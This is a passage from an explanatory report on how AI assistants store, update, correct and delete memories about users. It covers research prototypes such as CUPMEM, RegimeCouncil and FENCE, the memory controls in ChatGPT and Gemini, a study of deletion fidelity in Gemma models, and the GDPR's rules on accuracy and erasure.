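Most of the gain came from having the model list the candidates before either the model or code chose one. Once the model had a clean list, it usually picked the highest number correctly. But on the 205 questions with at least two candidates, code was right 95.6% of the time and the model 89.8%. Code also makes the same choice every time from the same list, and a developer can log and test it.

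The rule works only for questions about the present. On 45 questions about updated facts from LongMemEval, which uses ordinary dated conversations, the procedure got 26 right and a model answering directly got 29. The difference is too small to mean much. In one of the procedure's errors, the question asked for the user's previous status and the code returned the current one. Another question needed information collected over a period. In three more, the expected answer began with "yes" or "no" and the code returned only the fact.

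Keeping the newest statement can also be the wrong rule in conversation. If someone who has lived in Portland for a year reminisces about her flat in Seattle, her most recent mention of a home is the outdated one. The code would need to sort facts by when they were true, not by when she mentioned them. The rule also compares only statements about the same thing, so news of a broken leg would never replace a stored habit of cycling, even though the injury may have interrupted it.

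### Revising entries that depend on the change

CUPMEM, the prototype from *STALE*, tries to close that last gap. It sorts what it stores into ten areas of life, such as health and mobility or routine and transport. These contain 33 more specific slots. Some slots normally have one current value, such as how the user commutes, and others can hold several, such as her financial constraints. When a new conversation arrives, the system works through these steps:

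1. A model picks out the passages that bear on the user's current situation and ignores purely historical remarks. It turns each passage into a proposed update with a slot, a value, a confidence score and the supporting text.
2. The system compares each update with entries in the same slot, and adds it, uses it to refine or replace an entry, or does nothing.
3. It then searches for older entries that the update might undermine. It looks in the areas that the conversation touched, in areas that a model predicts the change will affect, and in a limited selection of everything else.
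4. A model judges each entry found this way. It can keep the entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the slot as unknown because the old value is no longer safe and the new one isn't clear.
5. When a question arrives, the system works out what the question takes for granted and checks that against the store. It answers only from entries that are still active, and treats stale ones as history.

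For the user who broke her leg, the injury is filed under health and mobility. The model predicts that it will affect her routine and transport, so the search finds the entry about cycling even though the two entries share no words. She hasn't said how she gets to work now, so the cautious choice is to mark her commute as unknown. The assistant then won't plan a bike route or assume that she takes the bus.

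CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's score on *STALE* from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the gain was very uneven. For changes to the same attribute, the system passed 91% of direct questions, 78% of questions with a false premise, and only 32% of practical requests, where nothing in the wording points to the old fact. For changes that spread from another attribute, the figures were 89%, 75% and 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, did better on the practical requests by reading the full history without any memory system.

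Step 5 probably explains much of this pattern. A question such as "does she still cycle?" contains an assumption that the system can look up, but to answer "How should I get to the office tomorrow?" the system first has to infer that the commute slot is relevant.

The same researchers built the system and the test. They fixed the slots before the evaluation and say they drew them up independently of the benchmark's list of attributes, but they acknowledge that facts that fit no slot remain a problem. All 1,200 questions are about facts that have changed, so the test would not penalize a system that retired entries too readily and kept forgetting things that were still true.

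All this checking costs about $0.37 for a history of 50 sessions and three questions, or less than a cent a session, compared with $0.02 in total for LightMem.

### After a complaint and before a correction

A system often detects that a memory is wrong before it has the correct information. For example, a user gives an answer a thumbs-down, or a delivery fails, while the old entry is still in memory. The user may have changed only her phone number, or she may have moved to another city, in which case the entries for her gym, dentist and commute are probably out of date too.

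Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeCouncil*, built a small program that decides, request by request, whether to use the stored fact or leave it out. It starts from a comparison:

d = u<sub>mem</sub> − u<sub>0</sub>

Here u<sub>mem</sub> is how well the answer did with the memory, and u<sub>0</sub> is how well an answer to the same request does without it. d is positive when the memory helped and negative when it hurt. Two "advisors" use these results. The local advisor uses only the latest result for the fact in question, and the global advisor adds up the 32 latest results across all facts. When they disagree, the program follows the local advisor, unless following the global one would have worked better over the last eight results.

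In one test, the stored entry for a user's 3–2 volleyball record was still correct. The local advisor had no clear evidence about that fact and would have left the entry out. Memory had recently been helping with other facts, so the program overruled the advisor and gave the right answer. In another test, the entry about a spare screwdriver had recently helped, although entries about other things had been failing. The program correctly stayed with the local advisor.

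The program did better than either advisor alone in all 30 settings. In the main tests, which had 16 facts and 352 requests each, the gain was about two points, from roughly 70% to 72%. A larger benefit is that stale entries spoil fewer answers. In a separate test with GPT-4o, always using memory scored 79.0%, and stale entries spoiled 20 answers. The program scored 81.0%, with five answers spoiled.

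The method performs worse when feedback is slow. On requests where the advisors disagreed, it went from leading the better advisor by 5.8 points to trailing it by 24.4 when results arrived 96 requests late. A variant that uses the global advisor whenever the local one has no evidence kept a lead of 6.2 points.

Kang and colleagues also removed words such as "currently" and "no longer" from the conversations, so that a model couldn't tell from the wording which fact was newer. This makes the problem harder than it often is in practice. When the store reflected changes after a single round of requests, using it every time scored 93.0%. The program is therefore a stopgap for slow updates, and a developer who can make updates faster should probably do that instead.

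### When to ask the user

When stored facts conflict and no rule can settle which is right, asking for clarification can. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested models on conflicts of this kind and scored them on skills such as noticing the conflict and judging how confident to be. The models' main weakness was seeking clarification.

Asking all the time would be no better, because users tire of questions just as they tire of approval prompts. As before, let b be the benefit of using a correct entry and c the harm of using a wrong one. Let q be the probability that the entry is still true and k the cost of interrupting the user. If she answers with the current fact, asking is worth b − k. Using the entry without asking is worth q × b − (1 − q) × c on average. Asking is therefore better than using the entry when

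(1 − q) × (b + c) > k

It also has to be better than leaving the entry out, which requires b to be greater than k.

Suppose a ten-month-old address has q = 0.9, a correct entry is worth 1 unit, and asking a question loses 0.5 units. If the assistant is about to send a parcel and a wrong address would lose 30 units, the left side is 3.1, so it should ask. If it is choosing a nearby café and a mistake would lose 1 unit, the left side is 0.2, so it should go ahead without asking.

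Rechecking a memory entry helps only if the agent uses it, so the agent should ask when a request depends on it. The expiry formula would have a system recheck a one-month project after three days, but that check is unnecessary if the user doesn't mention the project again. An assistant can also state its assumption while it works, as in "I've planned this from Oak Street", so the user only needs to reply if it's wrong.

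Some facts are unsuitable for routine checks, even when they are likely to have changed. A pregnancy lasts about nine months at most, so a system that relied only on dates might later ask the user how the baby is doing. But she may have had a miscarriage and not told the assistant. Similarly, a user who mentioned that her father was ill may not have told it that he died. In such cases, the system should stop relying on the entry and wait for the user to bring it up.

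## Letting users see, correct and delete what is stored

Users who can see what an assistant has stored about them can correct it without waiting to be asked. This became easier in 2026, when ChatGPT and Gemini each added a page summarising their profile of the user. But the summaries are incomplete, and deleting a line from one often leaves the same information stored elsewhere.

### What users can see and change

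OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the controls as of late October 2026. Engadget explains Gemini's new page, which Ellis (2026) tried out in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | A summary of what ChatGPT may use to personalise replies | A bulleted list, sorted into categories such as career and interests |
| Corrections | Type a correction, or highlight a passage and correct it | Rewrite any line, or type an instruction |
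| History | Earlier versions of saved memories, on some plans | A dated list of the changes made |
| Shown with a reply | "Sources", such as a past chat, file or email | A "Previous chats" label |
| Turning memory off | Keeps past chats | Stops new entries but keeps old ones |

In ChatGPT's Sources, the user can open a source, delete the chat it points to or mark it as irrelevant. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini's label may appear incorrectly. Google officially limits the summary page to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but it also worked on free accounts for Ellis and for the reviewer in Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you*.

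Claude sorts its memory into topics that users can edit. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting Anthropic introduced in August 2026 that by default keeps Claude from remembering topics such as health, religion and politics. All three assistants also offer a temporary or "incognito" chat that adds nothing to memory, though users have to choose it before they start.

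Similar-sounding controls can do different things. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant less likely to bring something up but deletes nothing. "Delete and turn off memory" removes the information shown in the summary but not the chats, so ChatGPT may learn the same things from them again if the user turns memory back on.

### Why the summary leaves things out

In ChatGPT, a background process called Dreaming compiles a memory from the user's chats, and according to OpenAI, the summary page shows a summary of that memory. The help page states that this summary can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually.

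In the Hindustan Times example, a chatbot steered a user towards better-paid jobs because she had once said she was stressed about money. If her summary listed only her profession and hobbies, she would find nothing there to correct. The Sources under the reply might show the old chat, but OpenAI cautions that they may not include every factor either.

Memory can also affect a reply before the model starts writing it. ChatGPT may use a stored location or diet to word a web search, so the results the model receives are already tailored to the user. A user might notice that every restaurant suggested is vegetarian, but would be less likely to notice that a search for news or medical advice had been narrowed in the same way.

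Asking the assistant what it remembers is a poor substitute for seeing the stored text. Ellis found that asking Gemini gave inconsistent results and didn't always reveal everything. The model writes another summary in response, and it can draw only on what the software has put in the context window for that question.

A company could let users see the full stored text behind the summary. Few would read all of it, but a user who got a strange answer could search it for the cause.

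### What a useful entry would show

Even the full text would not tell a user why an entry is there. Take "User prefers afternoon calls", the entry that began as a note about physiotherapy on Tuesday mornings. With four more pieces of information, she could work out what had gone wrong:

| Information | What it might show | What she could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A chat in March about physiotherapy, merged with a note about writing before lunch | The merge turned one morning a week into every morning |
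| Date | First written in March, last changed in May | The entry is older than the end of her treatment |
| Stated or inferred | Inferred | She never said this |
| Where it was used | A note to a booking agent in July | It caused the missed meeting, and another agent has a copy |

In 2024 OpenAI told users that ChatGPT's memories weren't linked to specific conversations. ChatGPT's Sources now provide those links for individual replies, and Gemini's history dates each change. Neither company mentions labelling which memories the user stated and which the system guessed, though this would make the list much quicker to check.

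The label and the source should come from the software's own log. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can give a plausible explanation of its behaviour that doesn't match the real cause. If a user asks why the assistant thinks she dislikes mornings, the model may make up a reason.

Provenance is harder to show for an entry compiled from many chats. If "User works in marketing" came from forty conversations about work, a list of them would be accurate but of little use. Xu and colleagues suggest that users need to know what would have to change for the information to stop influencing replies. Deleting one of the forty chats would probably change nothing, but deleting one chat might be enough for an entry based on a single remark.

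### Why a deleted fact can come back

Suppose the mother who once asked about her son's possible ADHD deletes "User is dealing with possible ADHD" from her profile. The information may still be in:

- the chat where she asked about it
- later chats where the assistant brought it up
- a draft letter to the school among her files
- the teacher's email in a connected account
- another entry derived from the first, such as "User needs short, structured tasks"

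OpenAI tells users to remove a fact from every place it appears, including archived chats, files and connected apps. Google likewise tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app that holds the information. If they do only one of these, Gemini can still find the fact in the remaining chats or app. Disconnecting an email account to remove one message also means the user can no longer use that connection for anything else.

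This is a lot of work to remove one sentence. If a user has a 90% chance of finding and deleting each of five copies, and the chances are independent, her chance of removing all five is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. She also can't use these controls to delete a copy that an agent has already put in an email or handed to another company's agent. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

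A background process that rereads old chats can recreate an entry the user has deleted. To prevent this without deleting the chats, the system has to keep a note of what not to store, and that note can reveal the deleted information. Ellis told Gemini to forget that she had two cats. Afterwards it couldn't give the number of cats, but it still had a record that she had changed something about cats in her memory. This hardly matters for cats, but a note that she had removed something about a pregnancy would reveal most of what she wanted to hide.

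A safer design would keep that note in a separate list that only the extraction software reads, and never put it in the context window. A dated history of changes, like Gemini's, has a similar problem if it keeps deleted text, because anyone else who uses the account could read it. But users also need that history to undo mistaken edits. Letting them clear single items would let them remove text they don't want others to see and keep the rest for undoing mistakes.

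### Comparing deletion with never having stored the fact

*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, July 2026, since revised) measures how closely deleting an exchange matches never having had it. It covers a model's internal memory rather than a text profile like ChatGPT's. As a model reads a conversation, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The key determines how much a later question draws on that token, and the value is what it draws. Ramesh calls each pair a row.

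Ramesh added software to Gemma 3, a family of small open models from Google, that records which exchange each row came from. It also adds a gate, which adjusts how much each row counts. In one example, a user describes three bikes, later reports buying a fourth, and separately gets a tourist office's phone number. She then asks the assistant to forget the fourth bike and keep the rest. The software proceeds as follows:

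1. It finds all the rows from the exchange about the fourth bike, including the assistant's reply, which repeated the new total.
2. It excludes those rows from anything the model uses to answer.
3. It recalculates the gate for the rows that remain.

For comparison, Ramesh ran the model again on the conversation with that exchange left out. If R is the record of the conversation and r the exchange to delete, perfect deletion would mean that for any question q,

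f(q; D<sub>r</sub>(B(R))) = f(q; B(R \ r))

B builds a memory from a record, D<sub>r</sub> deletes the rows of exchange r, and f gives the probabilities of the model's possible answers. The left side uses the edited memory, and the right side uses a memory built without the exchange. The two can differ because the model computed the later rows with the deleted exchange still in its context, so those rows may still reflect it.

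The main test used 96 conversation histories, built around 32 facts with three versions each. Ramesh deleted the exchange containing the fact and then asked about it:

| Method | Histories in which the model revealed the deleted answer |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to forget, with the exchange still stored | 54 |
| Excluding the exchange's rows | 15 |
| Running the conversation again without the exchange | 13 |

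The last figure is above zero because the model can sometimes get the answer from the remaining text or guess it. The difference between 15 and 13 could be due to chance.

In one history, a user said she was pre-approved for a mortgage of $350,000 and later updated the amount to $400,000. After Ramesh deleted the update, the model answered $350,000 with both the edited memory and the rerun. When it was only told to forget the update, it still answered $400,000. Another user had mislaid a screwdriver and later mentioned a spare. In one version of that history, after the mention of the spare was deleted, the model still said she had one when it used the edited memory, but said she didn't after the rerun.

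An instruction to forget can fail when the same question is asked many times. Ramesh asked 18 questions about invented people and sampled 200 answers to each. When the model was told to forget the records, it gave the exact deleted phrase at least once for all 18 questions. When the records were excluded instead, it did so for three, the same three that a model without the records could guess.

The edited memory still differed from one that had never held the record. Ramesh tested an attack that tries to tell the two apart from the probabilities the model assigns to the deleted answer. The attack's AUC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a memory that once held the record than to one that never did, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC was above 0.5 for each of the 16 records taken separately, ranging from 0.53 to 0.73. Pooling all the scores gave an AUC of only 0.517, because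 scores for different records lie on different scales and combining them obscured the differences within each record.

The attack needs access to probabilities that a chat app doesn't normally show, and it would often be wrong. It matters more when the mere existence of a record is sensitive, as with a record of a patient's visit to a particular clinic. In a smaller test on long histories, deletion made the removed answer less likely than if the exchange had never happened, so an unusually low probability could also suggest that something was deleted.

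Rerunning the conversation was the better method in these tests. Editing the memory took about 25 seconds, as long as rerunning the conversation on the modified model. Rerunning it on the ordinary model took 0.7 seconds. The timings cover eight short records, and Ramesh says the software did more recalculation than it needed to. The models are small. Ramesh also heads the company that publishes the code. In the main test, the text after each deleted exchange came from unrelated conversations. A real assistant might have spent weeks building on the deleted fact, which would leave more of it behind.

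When a user deletes a chat, the company can remove the entries in the user's text profile that were taken directly from it, or it can rebuild the whole profile from the remaining chats. Rebuilding also removes conclusions drawn from the deleted chat when the profile was rewritten earlier, such as "User needs short, structured tasks". If a later message repeats the deleted information, the rebuilt profile will still include it.

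### What people expect deletion to do

Earlier studies that Xu and colleagues review found that users don't fully know what assistants remember, are often surprised by it, and misunderstand what deleting data does. Xu and colleagues observed this directly in a study of 15 regular AI users. They gave the participants a chat app with a typical memory page and asked them to discuss an invented sensitive problem with the assistant. They then asked them to assume they didn't want the assistant to keep the information.

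Only three people found the memory page. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget, and two deleted the conversation. The app was the researchers' prototype, so these figures don't show how many people would find the controls in ChatGPT or Gemini. Still, asking the assistant is an understandable first step. In ChatGPT, such a request can delete a saved memory, but not mentions of the same information in past chats. A request that only adds an instruction to the conversation resembles the weakest method in Ramesh's test.

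Participants also doubted that deletion had worked. One deleted both the memory entries and the chat to "cover my bases" and still wasn't sure. Another asked the assistant to forget a phone number, got a confirmation, and then asked for the number as a test. The assistant said it didn't know, but the number was still visible further up the chat, and the participant concluded, "I don't believe it."

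That participant had good reason to be suspicious, because a model's statement that it has forgotten something is no evidence that the software deleted it. A useful confirmation would come from the software and list what it deleted, what it kept and when any remaining logs will expire.

### Keeping some information out of memory

Xu and colleagues propose deciding in advance what an assistant should never store. They asked 146 people in the United States about times they had wanted an AI to forget something, and collected 179 incidents. They drew up 15 categories from these incidents. Some are familiar from privacy law, such as health, finances and religious or political beliefs. Less familiar categories include negative self-image, emotional vulnerability, conflicts with colleagues or friends, and career information such as a secret job search.

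The last example shows why a list of sensitive subjects isn't enough. A user may want her assistant to know that she works in technology but not that she is looking for another job while still employed, even though both are facts about her work.

People often share such things because they need help with them. Some participants had also told an assistant more than they intended while upset, drunk or short of sleep. Xu and colleagues therefore want to let the assistant use the information in the current conversation without carrying it into later ones. Their prototype, FENCE, does this in four steps:

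1. The user chooses which of the 15 categories to protect. All of them are selected at the start.
2. A small model checks each message for those categories.
3. If it finds one, the software keeps the entire conversation out of memory and by default deletes it after 24 hours.
4. A banner names the category and lets the user keep the chat in her history, or allow it into memory after all.

The same 15 people tried FENCE and the ordinary memory page. Twelve found FENCE's memory behaviour easier to understand, and ten trusted it more. It didn't clearly reduce mental effort, since choosing categories and handling exceptions also took some thought.

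Xu and colleagues also conclude that participants didn't experience the stronger protection as a loss, but their study was unlikely to detect one. Each session lasted about an hour, while the problems caused by leaving something out of memory appear weeks later, when the assistant lacks that information. All the participants had also wanted an AI to forget something before, so they were more likely than most people to welcome stronger protection.

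The classifier misses some sensitive categories and wrongly flags others. On a test of 1,300 messages, Qwen3.5-9B, the model FENCE uses, found 82% of the category labels that at least two of three human raters had assigned. About a third of the labels it assigned didn't match the raters'. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, with a similar share of false alarms. Most of the test messages were sensitive by design. In everyday use, where most messages aren't sensitive, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of what the software blocks.

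Blocking a whole conversation can also remove much that the user wants to keep. One participant had chats that ran for months, so a single private remark would exclude everything else in them. Even a correct label doesn't always call for the same action. A novelist may want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. Someone who wants to keep health matters out of memory may still want it to remember a peanut allergy, and leaving that out could be dangerous.

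For that reason, a company should probably be slow to impose the full list on everyone. Blocking by default makes most sense for information that is risky to keep and rarely useful later, such as account numbers. Before saving health information, the system could ask the user once whether to keep it.

Companies set this limit differently. Claude's default covers some of the 15 categories but doesn't name emotional vulnerability or negative self-image. OpenAI repeats in *Your Year with ChatGPT* that it trains ChatGPT not to store health details unless asked, but acknowledges on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. Xu and colleagues want companies to publish their categories with borderline examples, report how reliably they detect information in those categories, and announce rule changes.

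They would apply the same rules to information from connected apps. Otherwise an assistant could avoid storing what a user said about her health and then store the same information from a clinic's email.

### What EU law requires

In the European Union, correcting and deleting personal data are legal rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes an assistant's memory of its user. Four of its provisions are especially relevant:

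| Provision | What it requires | In the physiotherapy example |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), accuracy | Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. | "User prefers afternoon calls" needs correcting |
| Article 5(1)(e), storage limitation | Companies may keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires | The reason for keeping the original note ends in May |
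| Article 16, rectification | People can have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay, and incomplete data completed | The user can have the missing end date added |
| Article 17, erasure | People can have data about them erased without undue delay on certain grounds, for example when its purpose no longer requires it | She can have the note about her treatment removed |

The duties in Article 5 apply even if the user never complains, so a company can't meet the accuracy requirement simply by providing an edit button. However, the duty to take "every reasonable step" doesn't oblige it to discover changes that nobody could have known about. Setting an expiry date is an obvious step for entries that contain an end date.

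The law sets no fixed period for keeping a preference, but ties retention to the purpose of the data. By default, Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months, and users can choose 3 or 36 months or turn automatic deletion off. Using one period for everything is a crude way to apply a rule based on purpose, because 18 months is far too long to keep a dinner reservation and may be too short for a conversation about an allergy.

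The right to erasure doesn't apply in some cases, such as when a company needs the data for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep it. Where it does apply, it covers the personal data itself, so deleting a memory entry isn't enough if the same fact remains in a chat that the user also wants erased. "Don't mention this again" would be hard to count as erasure, since it leaves the source in place.

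Inferences can be personal data too. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that the term covers opinions and assessments as well as objective facts. It also held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data for that reason. By the same reasoning, "User loves golf" is personal data about the man who goes to the course for his son, even though he never said it. The son also has rights over entries about himself, although he may not know they exist.

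It is less clear what makes a guess inaccurate. *Nowak* ties accuracy to the purpose for which someone holds the data, so a wrong exam answer is an accurate record of what the candidate knew. A company might similarly argue that "User may like golf" accurately records what the photos suggested. That argument looks weak if the assistant uses the entry to plan his birthday, because then it matters whether he likes golf. The ruling doesn't settle how regulators should treat a profile that a model keeps rewriting, or whether a company must also correct the conclusions it drew from a wrong entry.

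Xu and colleagues note that the GDPR's principles support limiting what assistants keep, but don't specify how information from a conversation should become lasting memory. When a summary page is incomplete, people can also use the GDPR to request a copy of the data a company holds about them, as participants in Dash and colleagues' study did.

### Whether anyone will look

All of these controls depend on people using them, and most people don't read settings pages. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, 12 of the 15 participants didn't find the memory page even when they had a specific reason to look for it. A company could offer an excellent page and claim that users were in control even if almost nobody opened it.

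A single check needn't take long, at least for saved memories. The 65 people in the study by Dash and colleagues had an average of about 32 short entries each, which someone could read in a few minutes. At the rates the study found, about three of these would be weakly supported or unsupported. But entries that are accurate in March may be stale by July, and few people would repeat the check every month.

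Showing entries when the assistant uses them takes the user less effort, because she sees only the few that affect her current request. ChatGPT's Sources do this, though a user has little reason to open them when an answer looks reasonable. The assistant can avoid that problem by stating the assumption in its reply. If it had written "I've turned down the morning slots because you prefer afternoon calls", the user with the supplier would have seen at once that the entry was out of date.

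Inspection also helps users who never check their own entries. A TechRadar reviewer checked Gemini's profile of him and found that it had mistaken product tests for interests, and Ellis found the leftover trace of her cats. Both faults probably affect many other users, and Google can fix them for everyone. Only some users need to look, provided they can see the actual entries and where they came from.

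Users who never check what is stored depend on the defaults, such as what the system stores without asking, how soon it expires old entries, and whether deleting a chat also deletes what the system learned from it. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it. A user who deletes a chat about her divorce probably expects what she said there to be deleted too. A better default would be to delete the memories drawn only from that chat unless she chooses to keep them.
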